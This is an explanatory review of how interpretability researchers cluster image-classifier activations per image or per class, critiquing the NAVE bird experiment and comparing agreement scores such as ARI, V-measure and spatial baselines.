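# Consistency between per-example and per-class concept clusters in neural network activations

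## What is clustered, and the two ways of doing it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "bird" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, result from training on many pictures and have no stated meaning. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained networks, and much of it tries to assign meanings to the activations. Clustering is among the simplest ways to do this. Researchers sort the activations into groups of similar ones, look at which parts of which pictures each group covers, and call the group a concept that the network has learned.

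Researchers can cluster the activations of one image at a time, or those of all the images in a class together. Both methods produce coloured patches laid over an image, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. There is little direct evidence on whether their results agree. *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows the two side by side for four bird images. The other evidence comes from related work, most of it also on image models.

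### A grid of vectors

A colour photograph is a grid of vectors, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) likewise describes the output of a hidden layer in a convolutional network (one that runs the same detectors over every part of the picture) as a grid of vectors. For one image, a layer outputs a block of h × w × c numbers. The first two dimensions form a spatial grid, usually coarser than the pixel grid, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the image. The third dimension runs over the channels, one per detector, and deep layers often have 256 or 512 of them. A layer with a 7 × 7 grid and 512 channels therefore turns a photograph into 49 lists of 512 numbers, called position vectors.

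Vision transformers, the other common design, divide the image into square patches at the start and keep one vector per patch through all their layers. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, treat these patch vectors as the same kind of object as convolutional position vectors, and the clustering procedures carry over unchanged. However, they caution that a transformer mixes information between distant patches from its early layers on, so a vector's content may come from elsewhere in the image. One feature, which they label "despair", was strongest on irrelevant background, but their tracing method located the evidence for it in spilled pills elsewhere in the image. That feature came from a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts) rather than from clustering, but the same mixing affects any cluster of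 patch vectors.

A position vector can also combine several layers. Boubekki and colleagues enlarge each layer's grid to a common size, rescale the values, and join the layers' values at each position into one longer vector.

### From vectors to segments, and from segments to concepts

The usual way to cluster these vectors is k-means. The user picks a number K, and the algorithm starts from K points called centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it reduces is the total squared distance from vectors to their centres,

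Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ₐ₍ᵢ₎₎‖²,

where xᵢ is a vector, a(i) the number of its cluster and μ that cluster's centre. The result need not be the best possible one, and it can depend on where the centres started. Boubekki and colleagues noticed no significant variance between runs with different starts, although they also list this dependence as the main limitation of their method.

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree instead. In its bottom-up form, each vector starts as its own cluster, the algorithm merges two clusters at a time, and the analyst cuts the finished tree at some level to get K clusters. The rule for choosing which two to merge varies; the bird experiment used Ward linkage. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) uses a tree because, unlike k-means, it doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, though the analyst must still choose a distance threshold at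 which merging stops.

Some work uses matrix factorization, which represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few basis vectors. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a method in which k-means is a special case of factorization, with each vector having a weight of one on a single basis vector and zero on the others. Collins and colleagues also use factorization and regard their factors as cluster centres.

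Once every position has a cluster number, colouring the grid by number and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a segmentation of the image. Neither k-means nor standard hierarchical clustering uses the coordinates of the positions, so shuffling the vectors beforehand would not change which of them are grouped together. Collins and colleagues make the same point about their factorization. If the colours still form compact regions, such as a head or a stretch of sky, the compactness comes from the activations. Some compactness would be expected in almost any convolutional network, because neighbouring positions draw on overlapping parts of the image and therefore have similar activations.

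Boubekki and colleagues call these regions concepts for roughly the following reason. A trained network places similar images close together in its final representation, so if two images are close together, the network must have recognised similar concepts in them. Recognition happens gradually, layer by layer, so traces of those concepts should appear in the intermediate activations, at approximately the right place in the image. Boubekki and colleagues then use "cluster", "segment" and "concept" interchangeably. The weak step is the inference from closeness to shared concepts, since two images could also end up close together because they share a colour or texture that nobody would call a concept.

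There is a rival usage in which a concept is a direction in activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a growing consensus for it in research on language models. The two usages are closer than they sound, because a cluster has a mean and the mean is a vector. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) takes exactly this route and uses each k-means centre,

vⱼ = (1/|Cⱼ|) Σ z(x), summed over the members x of cluster Cⱼ,

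as a concept vector, where z(x) is the activation vector of x. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) concedes that a concept is "elusive to define". The working sense here is modest: a concept is a cluster or a direction that somebody interprets as something the network has learned to recognise. The interpretation is a further claim, and a clustering alone does not establish it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, credit clustering with being falsifiable, since one can test how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour, but fault it for identifying no causal mechanism.

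### One image at a time, or a whole class together

An image clustering uses the position vectors of only one image. *Discovering Semantic Granularity in Images through Clustering of Pretrained Visual Representations* (2026), for example, gives each pixel of an image a vector, clusters those vectors hierarchically, and repeats this for several values of K. A class clustering pools the position vectors of all images of a class and clusters the pool once. The corresponding terms in computer vision are segmentation and co-segmentation. Collins and colleagues describe segmentation as dividing a single image into regions, and co-segmentation as dividing several images jointly, which produces a correspondence between regions in different images. They pool the vectors by stacking them, so n images with h × w positions each become one matrix with n·h·w rows and c columns.

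An invented example illustrates the effect of pooling. It has three bird images with four positions each, and a layer with two channels. The first channel responds to smooth blue surfaces and the second to feathers. The table gives the twelve position vectors, their labels when each image is clustered separately with K = 2, and their labels when all twelve vectors are clustered together with K = 3.

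| Image | Position | What is there | Vector | Image clustering | Class clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top left | sky | (9, 0) | 1 | X |
| A | top right | sky | (9, 1) | 1 | X |
| A | bottom left | bird | (1, 9) | 2 | Y |
| A | bottom right | bird | (2, 9) | 2 | Y |
| B | top left | bird | (4, 9) | 1 | Y |
| B | top right | bird | (5, 9) | 1 | Y |
| B | bottom left | sky | (12, 0) | 2 | X |
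| B | bottom right | sky | (12, 1) | 2 | X |
| C | top left | leaves | (0, 0) | 1 | Z |
| C | top right | bird | (1, 6) | 2 | Y |
| C | bottom left | leaves | (1, 0) | 1 | Z |
| C | bottom right | bird | (2, 6) | 2 | Y |

Label 1 covers sky in image A, bird in image B and leaves in image C. The numbers only distinguish the two groups within an image, and another run could swap them. Label Y covers bird in all three images, because the same centre, at (2.5, 8), was used for all twelve vectors. Someone who looks at a few patches from cluster Y and names it "bird" has therefore named it for every image of the class, including images added later, whose vectors are simply assigned to the nearest centre. A description of cluster 2 in image A applies only to that image. For 800 images with five clusters each, a person would have to write 4,000 descriptions and then decide which of them mean the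 same thing.

The same problem arises wherever people cluster images separately. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024), which works on microscope images of tissue, notes that "Tumor" could be the first concept in one image and the third in another, and uses centres from a shared k-means clustering to get common labels. *Robust Motion Segmentation from Pairwise Matches* (2019) describes labels from separately treated images as differing by a permutation, which suggests that reordering them would be enough. In the example, reordering would be enough for A and B, but not for C, which has leaves and no sky. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) computes groups by factorizing the activations of a single image, and says that reusing those groups on another image would not be effective at all.

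### Positions, channels and whole images

Reports of "clustered activations" may refer to clusters of positions or of other slices of a layer's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures a layer's output for one image as a cube that can be sliced in more than one direction, with two axes for position and one for channel.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) clusters the channels in one layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. It reduces each channel to a single value per image and groups the channels by similarity. Each cluster is a set of detectors, and a single position in an image may activate detectors from several clusters. When positions are clustered instead, each one belongs to exactly one cluster. Agreement between two groupings of channels would therefore not show whether two segmentations of a bird coincide.

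*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) clusters whole images. For convolutional layers, it can first summarise each channel over all positions, for instance by its maximum or mean, because an animal's position in the picture doesn't change what it is. Each image then has one vector, and a cluster is a set of images with similar activations in that layer. The summary removes the positions, so the clusters don't segment the images. *Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters 150,000 whole images at each block of a vision transformer. The names that a language model proposed for one block's clusters include "Cloudy backgrounds" and "Natural perches", which sound like regions of a picture even though each cluster contains whole images. In *MixAtlas* (2026), annotators look at a small random sample from each of ten clusters of images and label the whole cluster by what dominates.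 This works because all the images share one set of centres, as they do with class clusters of positions.

Other methods cut images up before the network processes them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) divides each image into superpixels (small patches of similar colour), runs each patch through the network separately, and clusters the resulting activations within each class. The superpixel algorithm sets the patch boundaries, and the activations determine only which patches are grouped together. In text, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector, which is a closer counterpart to a position vector. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* pools nearly 25 million token vectors from 50,000 documents and splits them into a tree of clusters by repeated k-means.

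### The question in two parts

Given a trained network, a layer or stack of layers, a class of images, and two numbers of clusters (image K and class K), consistency between the image clustering and the class clustering has two parts. Within-image agreement is whether the class clustering divides a given image the same way as that image's own clustering, considering only which positions are grouped together and not their labels. Reuse across images is whether a class cluster occurs in many images of the class or in only one or a few.

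In the table, the two clusterings separate the same positions in every image, so within-image agreement is perfect. Reuse varies, with cluster Y occurring in all three images, X in two, and Z in one. With K = 6, the best k-means solution on the same twelve vectors gives each image two clusters of its own, because the bird vectors of image A are closer to each other than to those of B or C, and the same is true of the sky vectors. Agreement within each image is still perfect, but no class cluster occurs in more than one image, so the pooled clustering only repeats the three separate ones under new labels. With K = 2, the best solution has one cluster for sky and one for everything else. Both clusters recur, but image C now lies entirely in the second, so the division between bird and leaves that its own clustering found is lost.

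A picture in which the two segmentations look alike can show only the first kind of consistency, unless it also tracks the shared labels over many images. Researchers who pool activations have independently encountered the second kind. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* mentions clusters made up of many segments of the same type of grass, all from one image. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, cluster pooled position vectors from all classes of a data set into 32 groups and call a group "shared" only if it is present in every sample of a class that they examine. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they found five shared groups that helped raise its confidence in the digit 7.

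Requiring a class cluster to appear in every image is probably too strict for photographs. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, point out that a steering wheel can be a key concept for the class "car" although many pictures of cars do not show one. A class cluster for steering wheels that appeared in a third of the images might therefore be correct. Reuse is a matter of degree, and how much to expect depends on how often the concept appears in the images.

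## The experiment in which the two clusterings looked alike

The bird experiment grew out of earlier work on single images. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) took image regions from the network's own activations to avoid the separate segmentation algorithms that some explanation methods rely on. Later that year, *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) presented Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE), a method that can cluster either one image or a whole class. The class version was meant for following a cluster across several pictures and inferring its meaning from what it covers in each.

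### From photograph to clusters

The network is a ResNet18 trained on STL-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including "bird". It has four main stages, which the paper calls residual blocks, and the experiment uses the last three.

1. Pass an image through the network and keep the output of each of the three blocks.
2. Enlarge the three outputs to one common grid by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value from a 4 × 4 neighbourhood of old ones.
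3. At every position, divide each block's vector by its own length, so that it has length 1.
4. Divide the result by one plus the number of channels in that block.
5. Join the three vectors at each position end to end. This gives the position vector.
6. Cluster the position vectors, either those of one image (K = 5) or those of all the bird images together (K = 10).
7. Colour each position by its cluster.

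NAVE uses k-means by default. For the birds, Boubekki and colleagues chose hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage, which at each step merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between points and their cluster means. This method gives the same result on every run but takes much more computation than k-means.

The two divisions in steps 3 and 4 determine how much each block counts. Let cⱼ be the number of channels in block j, and θⱼ the angle between the vectors that two positions have in that block. The squared distance between the two joined vectors is then

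d² = Σⱼ 2(1 − cos θⱼ) / (1 + cⱼ)².

The table shows this calculation for a standard ResNet18. The grid sizes assume that the photographs enter the network at STL-10's original 96 × 96 pixels.

| Block | Grid | Channels | Vector length after step 4 | Share of d² if all three angles are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 × 12 | 128 | 1/129 | 76% |
| 3 | 6 × 6 | 256 | 1/257 | 19% |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 512 | 1/513 | 5% |

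Step 3 already balances the blocks, because it makes each one contribute a vector of length 1. The divisions in step 4, which Boubekki and colleagues describe as a way to balance blocks with different numbers of channels, unbalance them again. If the experiment followed the printed algorithm, an angular difference in block 2 counted almost sixteen times as much as an equal one in block 4, the block that feeds the network's final decision. The bird clusters would then mostly reflect activations from the middle of the network.

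A test in a later version of the paper suggests that this weighting affects the results. Boubekki and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name the class of an STL-10 image from its NAVE clusters alone, this time using k-means and a larger network, ResNet50. With three blocks, it was right for 86.2% of the test images when both divisions were used and 90.2% when step 4 was left out. With blocks 3 and 4 only, leaving out step 4 raised the accuracy from 89.5% to 90.0%. They attribute the milder effect to those two blocks having equal numbers of channels in their modified network. If so, step 4 shrinks all vectors by the same factor and cannot change which clustering is best, and the half-point difference is probably random variation, much smaller than the four-point difference with three blocks. On another task, finding the main object in a photograph, leaving out step 4 made the three-block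 version slightly worse (59.3% against 60.5%), so the step is not clearly a mistake. But it does affect the clusters, and for the birds it favours the shallowest of the three blocks.

### What the bird pictures show

For each selected bird, the main figure places the image clustering beside the class clustering. Boubekki and colleagues' observations cover both parts of the consistency question. They note that the class clusters behave consistently across images, with backgrounds falling into cluster 1 or cluster 2. They also judge that the image and class clusterings of the same bird look much alike.

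They give most attention to class cluster 8, which they leave uncoloured in the figure so that the photograph shows through. It gathers heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, and also watermarks. In every example they selected, one of the image's own five clusters covers roughly the same area as cluster 8. This is the paper's most specific claim of agreement, and it is more informative than agreement about the background would be, because a patch around an eye takes up little of one photograph and a tiny part of the whole pool. Ward linkage could easily have merged it into something larger in reducing the tree to ten clusters.

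Still, the claim is only about whether one of the ten class clusters has a match among the image clusters. It doesn't cover whether each of the five image clusters has a match among the class clusters. The different values of K also limit how well the two clusterings can match, because they can coincide exactly only in an image where exactly five of the ten class clusters appear.

The same paper shows patches from other test images that fall under three of the class clusters. In these images, cluster 8 covers mainly heads and eyes, and sometimes long feathers. Cluster 1 covers backgrounds and cluster 10 covers structured patterns, both with some errors. Boubekki and colleagues note that cluster 8 does not occur in all bird images. It doesn't have to, just as a cluster for steering wheels would not have to occur in every picture of a car. But without a count of the images in which it does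 occur, the examples only suggest that it is reused. In the supplement, cluster 8 also appears both in test birds that the network classified correctly and in ones it did not, so its presence is not enough for the network to classify an image as a bird. NAVE leaves out the network's final classification step, and Boubekki and colleagues do not present it as an explanation of predictions.

Their interpretation of cluster 8 goes beyond what the pictures show. They argue that since heads, tails and eyes look different from one another, the network must have grouped them because it recognises them as high-level concepts related to birds. They take this as a sign that NAVE extracts what the network has learned. But the cluster also includes watermarks, which are not parts of a bird. Watermarks, eyes and feather tips all have fine detail that contrasts sharply with smoother surroundings. Clusters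 1 and 10 can also be described in simple visual terms, as plain areas and as regular patterns. The weighting in step 4 makes this simpler interpretation more plausible, because it reduces the influence of the deepest activations, where one would most expect to find knowledge of birds.

The class clustering contains only bird images, so the experiment cannot show whether a cluster represents bird parts or sharp small details. A cluster for sharp small details would also appear in photographs of aeroplanes, covering wing tips and lettering, while a cluster for bird parts should be rare there. An easy test would be to assign the position vectors of the other nine STL-10 classes to the ten bird clusters. The result would not change the finding that the two clusterings agree, since they could agree perfectly even if the clusters represent sharp details.

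Boubekki and colleagues also ran two other concept methods, CRAFT and CONE-SHAP, on the same birds, and a later version of the paper adds a third, VCC. They judge NAVE's class clusters to be more consistent. They point to a CONE-SHAP cluster that covers parts of a chicken in one picture and ocean behind seagulls in others, an owl whose two eyes are treated differently, and several concepts that overlap at the edge of a hummingbird picture. These are their own readings of a figure, and the set-up explains some of the contrast. CRAFT produces a separate heat map for each concept, and they kept the strongest tenth of each map, so its concepts can overlap, whereas NAVE gives every position exactly one cluster. CRAFT also works from the coarse final output of the network, while NAVE has the finer grids of earlier blocks. The comparison shows how different methods' class concepts look, but does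 not test whether class clusters match image clusters better in NAVE than in another method.

### Differences between the versions

The paper's several versions describe the experiment somewhat differently. The first, from November 2024, shows six birds, and a later one shows four. One version calls the image and class clusterings "quite similar" and another calls them "consistent with each other". Neither phrase is based on a measurement, so the change in wording isn't evidence that the agreement became stronger or weaker.

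A more important discrepancy is whether the class clusters were computed from the bird class's test images, as in one version, or from its training images, as in another. STL-10 has 800 test images and 500 labelled training images per class, and the birds in the figure appear to be test images. If the clusters were also computed from test images, the birds in the figure helped form the clusters shown on them. This would hardly inflate the agreement, since each bird is only one of 800 images, but the figure would then not show how well the clusters carry over to new images.

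If the class clustering used the training images, the figure does show clusters carrying over to new images, but the printed algorithm omits a step that trees need. With k-means, a new vector joins the cluster with the nearest centre, but a tree of merges includes only the original vectors. Labelling a new bird therefore requires an added rule, such as assigning each vector to the cluster with the nearest mean. This rule can place even the original vectors in different clusters than the tree did, because the tree never revises an early merge. Some of the similarity or difference between the two clusterings could therefore come from the added rule.

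Anyone who repeats the experiment from the text alone has to choose the set of images, the size of the grid and the rule for new images. Released code would settle these choices. A footnote in the paper promises a public implementation upon acceptance, but all of these versions are preprints, which are manuscripts posted without review by a journal or conference.

The later version adds some numerical evidence about class clusters, but not about their agreement with image clusters. In the classification test, Boubekki and colleagues computed 20 clusters for each of the ten STL-10 classes from 500 training images per class, and merged them into one set of 200. They described each image only by the share of its area that each cluster covered, and gave these shares to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. With blocks 3 and 4, the forest classified 89.5% of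 the test images correctly, compared with 87.6% for the network itself. With the three-block combination used in the bird experiment, it classified 86.2% correctly.

Such accuracy would be hard to explain if most clusters each belonged to only one or a few training images, because those clusters would seldom appear in test images in any regular way. The result therefore suggests that clusters recur across images, or at least that enough of them do to tell ten classes apart. It does not show which clusters recur, and a few reliable ones per class might be enough. It also does not show whether the two clusterings agree within an image, because the shares do not record positions. Two clusterings could divide a bird in completely different ways and still produce the same list of shares.

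Another result in the later version is consistent with this. On a set of everyday photographs, Boubekki and colleagues compared computing new clusters for every batch of test images with reusing the clusters from the first batch. Reusing them gave better segmentation scores. They had not expected this and say it needs further investigation.

### How much the pictures can establish

The evidence for agreement comes from one class, one small network and a few bird images that Boubekki and colleagues selected. Even a random sample this small would be weak evidence. If six randomly drawn bird images all showed good agreement, the two clusterings could still disagree in up to 39% of bird images, at 95% confidence. With four images, the figure is 53%. These limits don't apply to selected images, which may be the clearest examples. The paper uses the images to illustrate its method, and choosing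 clear examples is normal for that purpose.

The viewers also knew what they were looking for. Grobrugge (2025), in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, notes that explanations of single predictions are vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The same bias can affect a comparison of two coloured maps of a bird. The colours do not correspond between the maps, so the viewer has to decide which region on the left matches which on the right, and will naturally choose the pairing that fits best. The procedure does not specify how much two regions must overlap to count as a match. An agreement score would have specified this, but Boubekki and colleagues report none for this comparison.

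A score would also need a baseline, because any two segmentations of a bird photograph tend to resemble each other. If plain sky fills 70% of the picture and both clusterings keep the sky in one piece, the two maps match across that 70%, however they divide the bird. Boubekki and colleagues used untrained networks as a baseline when they scored how well NAVE locates objects, and an untrained ResNet18 would have been just as useful here. If its image and class clusterings resembled each other as closely as those of the trained network, the resemblance would not be evidence of anything the trained network had learned.

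Part of the resemblance comes from the procedure. Both clusterings use the same position vectors for a given bird and differ only in which other vectors are clustered with them. Any strong contrast among the bird's vectors, such as between a dark head and a pale sky, will tend to produce a boundary in both. Agreement is therefore much less surprising than it would be between two independent measurements.

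The enlargement in step 2 adds to the similarity. It turns a 3 × 3 grid of 9 vectors into a 12 × 12 grid of 144, most of which are blends of their neighbours. This makes adjacent positions more alike, so both clusterings form smooth, compact regions whose edges tend to fall where the blended values change fastest. The two maps then look similar even if clustering the original nine vectors would have given less tidy maps.

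How much interpolation matters for the birds depends on the grid. Boubekki and colleagues recommend using the grid of the first block that goes into the clustering, which here is block 2. On that grid, block 2 needs no enlargement and gets about three quarters of the weight in step 4, so interpolation would account for only a modest part of the smoothness. On a finer grid, interpolation would smooth all three blocks and have a larger effect. Repeating the comparison with a single block on its original grid would avoid interpolation.

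## How to measure agreement between the two clusterings

The clusterings behind the bird pictures are enough to score their agreement. For each position in one image, we look up its label in the image clustering and its label in the class clustering, then count how many positions have each pair of labels.

Suppose an image has 100 positions, and its own clustering divides them into clusters of 60 and 40. The class clustering has ten clusters, but only four occur in this image. Two of them split the cluster of 60 into 30 and 30, and the other two split the cluster of 40 into 30 and 10.

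| | Class cluster 2 | Class cluster 5 | Class cluster 6 | Class cluster 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cluster 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Image cluster 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Every class cluster lies inside a single image cluster, so the class clustering keeps the boundary between image clusters and adds finer divisions. Whether this counts as full agreement depends on what one wants to know, and the common scores for it differ widely.

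### Scores for a single image

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on pairs of positions. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, write it in terms of four counts. N is the number of all pairs, P the number that the image clustering puts together, Q the number that the class clustering puts together, and T the number that both put together. Then

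ARI = (T − PQ/N) / (½(P + Q) − PQ/N).

The term PQ/N is the average value of T if one shuffles the class labels at random over the image. In the example N is 4,950, P is 2,550, and Q and T are both 1,350, so

ARI = (1350 − 695.5) / (1950 − 695.5) ≈ 0.52.

The ARI penalises every pair that one clustering joins and the other separates, regardless of which one separates it. For this image, the class clustering separates 1,200 pairs that the image clustering joins, and joins none that the image clustering separates. Warrens and van der Hoef show that the ARI is the harmonic mean of two one-directional scores, which are 1 and 0.35 here. The ARI of 0.52 doesn't show that agreement is perfect in one direction.

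Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, keep the directions apart. Their scores use entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain a label is. Let H(I) be the entropy of the image labels and H(I | C) the entropy that remains once one knows the class label, and define H(C) and H(C | I) in the same way with the roles exchanged. With the image clustering as the reference,

homogeneity = 1 − H(I | C) / H(I),

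completeness = 1 − H(C | I) / H(C).

Homogeneity falls when a class cluster contains positions from more than one image cluster, and completeness falls when an image cluster is split among several class clusters. In the example, the class label of a position always determines its image label, so H(I | C) is 0 and homogeneity is 1. Knowing the image label still leaves 0.925 of the 1.896 bits of entropy in the class labels, so completeness is 1 − 0.925/1.896, or about 0.51.

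A further option is to pair the clusters off. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap, and the score is the share of positions that fall in paired clusters:

overlap = (1/n) · max Σ nᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎,

where n is the number of positions, nᵢⱼ the number with image label i and class label j, and π(i) the class cluster paired with image cluster i. This score penalises every position outside the pairs. In the example each image cluster keeps one partner with 30 positions, and the overlap is 0.60.

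The table below compares the nested clustering with two other class clusterings of the same image. In the "straddling" clustering, class clusters 5 and 9 merge, so one cluster crosses the image's own boundary. The "displaced" clustering has only two class clusters, of 60 and 40 positions, but 7 positions on each side of the boundary have the wrong label.

| | Nested | Straddling | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
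| ARI | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Homogeneity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Completeness | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Overlap after matching | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The ARI is nearly the same for a clustering that preserves the boundary exactly and one that misplaces 14% of the positions. Matching scores the displaced clustering highest and the other two equally, because the score doesn't depend on how the unpaired positions are grouped. Rosenberg and Hirschberg call this weakness the "problem of matching". Homogeneity is the only one of the four measures that shows the nesting.

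For the bird experiment, with five image clusters and ten class clusters, homogeneity is therefore the fairer test of whether each class cluster stays within a single image cluster. But homogeneity is easy to inflate, since a class clustering that gives every position its own label scores 1. Even random labels score above 0 on a coarse grid. With 50 positions, divided into five image clusters of ten and ten class clusters of five, shuffled labels give an average homogeneity of 0.29. Completeness can be inflated by using too few clusters, since a single class cluster over the whole image scores 1. It makes sense to report both measures and the number of class clusters present, ideally for several values of K.

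All four scores are poor measures of agreement on small clusters. Warrens and van der Hoef show that the ARI weights each cluster by its number of pairs, which grows with the square of its size. In a bird photograph with 144 positions, for example, 100 might be sky, 38 the bird's body and 6 its eye. If the class clustering reproduces the sky exactly but merges the eye into the body, the ARI is still 0.96. Class cluster 8 in the bird experiment was of this kind.

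Scoring each cluster individually would better test whether it has a match. For two clusters, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of positions in both divided by the number in at least one. In the example, the eye's best match has an IoU of 6/44, or 0.14. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which evaluates methods for finding objects in images, averages these values over all reference regions, giving each region equal weight regardless of size. That average would be 0.67 for the bird photograph.

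### Why the chance correction is too lenient for images

The ARI is 0 on average for random clusterings, where "random" usually means that only the cluster sizes are fixed (*Normalised clustering accuracy*, 2022). Applied to a photograph, this model scatters the labels over the grid, whereas real segmentations consist of compact patches. Two compact segmentations overlap more than two scattered ones, even if they are unrelated.

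A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Two maps of a 10 × 10 grid each mark a band that covers half the grid, either five columns wide or five rows high. The direction and position of each band are chosen at random, and a band that runs over one edge continues at the opposite edge. The two maps are independent, yet their average ARI is 0.17, and 30% of pairs score 0.35 or more. Photographs are less regular, so these figures do not apply to them, but the error is in the same direction.

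*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) points out that the zero of an adjusted score depends on the random model. It derives two alternatives to the usual model, but neither accounts for the items' positions. It also allows one-sided comparisons, which hold one clustering fixed and randomise only the other. This approach is a useful template for images. If S is the unadjusted score, whose maximum is 1, and B is its average under a suitable baseline, the corrected score is (S − B)/(1 − B). Applying this formula still requires finding a baseline that produces realistic maps.

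### Baselines that keep the maps smooth

The simplest source of realistic maps is other images of the same class. For a photograph of a bird, one can overlay the image clusterings of a few hundred other bird photographs on its class clustering and score each one. These maps have natural shapes and typical compositions, such as a bird in the middle with plain background around it. If the photograph's own image clustering scores no better than most of the others, the agreement comes from what bird photographs have in common.

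Shifting the labels is an alternative that needs only one image. The analyst repeatedly moves one map by a random distance relative to the other and rescores the pair. Statisticians use the same idea to test whether two spatial patterns are related. Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) explain in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* that a shift breaks any link between the patterns but leaves the structure within each intact.

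The standard procedure causes problems at the edges because it wraps whatever leaves one side of the grid round to the other, which puts unrelated parts of the picture next to each other. Only the shifted maps have this seam, so the original pair stands out too easily. In simulations by Mrkvička and colleagues, the test too often detected relationships between independent patterns. They instead scored only the area where the shifted and fixed maps still overlap, then rescaled the scores because those from smaller areas vary more. This reduced false alarms to an acceptable level and detected real relationships better than the other variants they tried. They tested it on continuous measurements with covariance as the score, so using it with cluster labels and the ARI would require estimating the rescaling from the shifted scores.

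Shifts work less well for photographs than for maps of soil or vegetation. The method assumes that a pattern has the same statistical properties everywhere, but birds tend to be in the middle of the frame. A shifted bird ends up in a corner, where it overlaps less with the other map than a centered bird from an unrelated photograph would, so the baseline comes out too low. Coarse grids also allow too few shifts. A 12 × 12 grid with wrapping has 144 placements, including the original, but a 3 × 3 grid has only nine. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/9, so no single image could reach the usual 5% significance level.

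A third baseline uses only the pixels. It divides the photograph into as many superpixels as there are image clusters and scores them against the class clustering. If the superpixels agree with the class clustering as well as the image clusters do, visible colour edges are enough to explain the agreement without the network's activations. The other two baselines cannot show this because they estimate agreement between unrelated maps.

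Even cruder baselines than these have matched or beaten trained systems. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* divides images into regular blocks regardless of content, and on synthetic scenes two trained object-finding methods did about as well as the blocks. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023) tests a baseline that gives every pixel of an image the same label. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, this scores an ARI of 0.499 when the background is left out, while the best published result was 0.296. Many of these photographs have one dominant object, and a single label keeps it whole. Anyone who removes the sky from a bird comparison so that it doesn't dominate the score should check what a single label scores on the rest.

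### Measuring reuse across images

None of the scores so far measures whether a class cluster recurs across images. All of them would be perfect for the K = 6 solution in the three-image example, even though no class cluster recurs in it. Measuring reuse requires counting, for every image m and class cluster k, the positions mₖ that the cluster covers in that image.

The share of images in which a cluster occurs is the more direct measure. It needs a minimum size, such as 2% of the grid, so that a single stray position doesn't count as an occurrence. The share ignores how unevenly the cluster's members are distributed, which entropy captures. If pₘ is the fraction of the cluster's members that lie in image m, then

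H = −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ,

and 2ᴴ is the effective number of images, meaning the number of equally represented images that would give the same entropy. In the earlier example with K = 3, the clusters for bird, sky and leaves have effective numbers of 3, 2 and 1.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a cluster has 100 positions in one photograph of a lawn and one position in each of 100 other photographs. It occurs in 101 images, but its effective number is 20. Applying the minimum size leaves it in just one image. A cluster like this may represent just that one lawn.

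As with the steering wheels, the right amount of reuse depends on the concept, so someone has to label a sample of images, for instance by whether the bird's wings are open. How the cluster's area varies across images then matters more than its total area. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) records a similar pattern for features in a vision model, as the mean activation of each feature on each of 50,000 images. For a class cluster, one can list the area it covers in each image and compare that list directly with the labels.

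### Comparing whole trees

Hierarchical clustering lets researchers compare the two analyses without first choosing where to cut the trees. The class tree contains the positions of all images, but deleting those outside one image leaves a smaller tree over the same positions as that image's own tree.

The cophenetic correlation compares the heights of the merges. For every pair of positions, one notes the height at which the two first come together in each tree, and then correlates the two lists of heights. The Fowlkes-Mallows curve compares the groupings instead. One cuts both trees into k clusters and computes, with the same pair counts as for the ARI,

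Bₖ = T / √(PQ),

for every k from 2 upwards.

In an example with four positions a, b, c and d, the image tree joins a and b at height 1, c and d at height 2, and the two pairs at height 10. The class tree joins a and b at height 2, then adds c at 6 and d at 9. The cophenetic correlation of 0.43 shows only that the trees are somewhat alike, while the Bₖ curve shows where they agree and differ. B₃ is 1 because both trees join a and b first. B₂ is 0.41 because, at two clusters, the image tree has two pairs while the class tree has a group of three and a single position.

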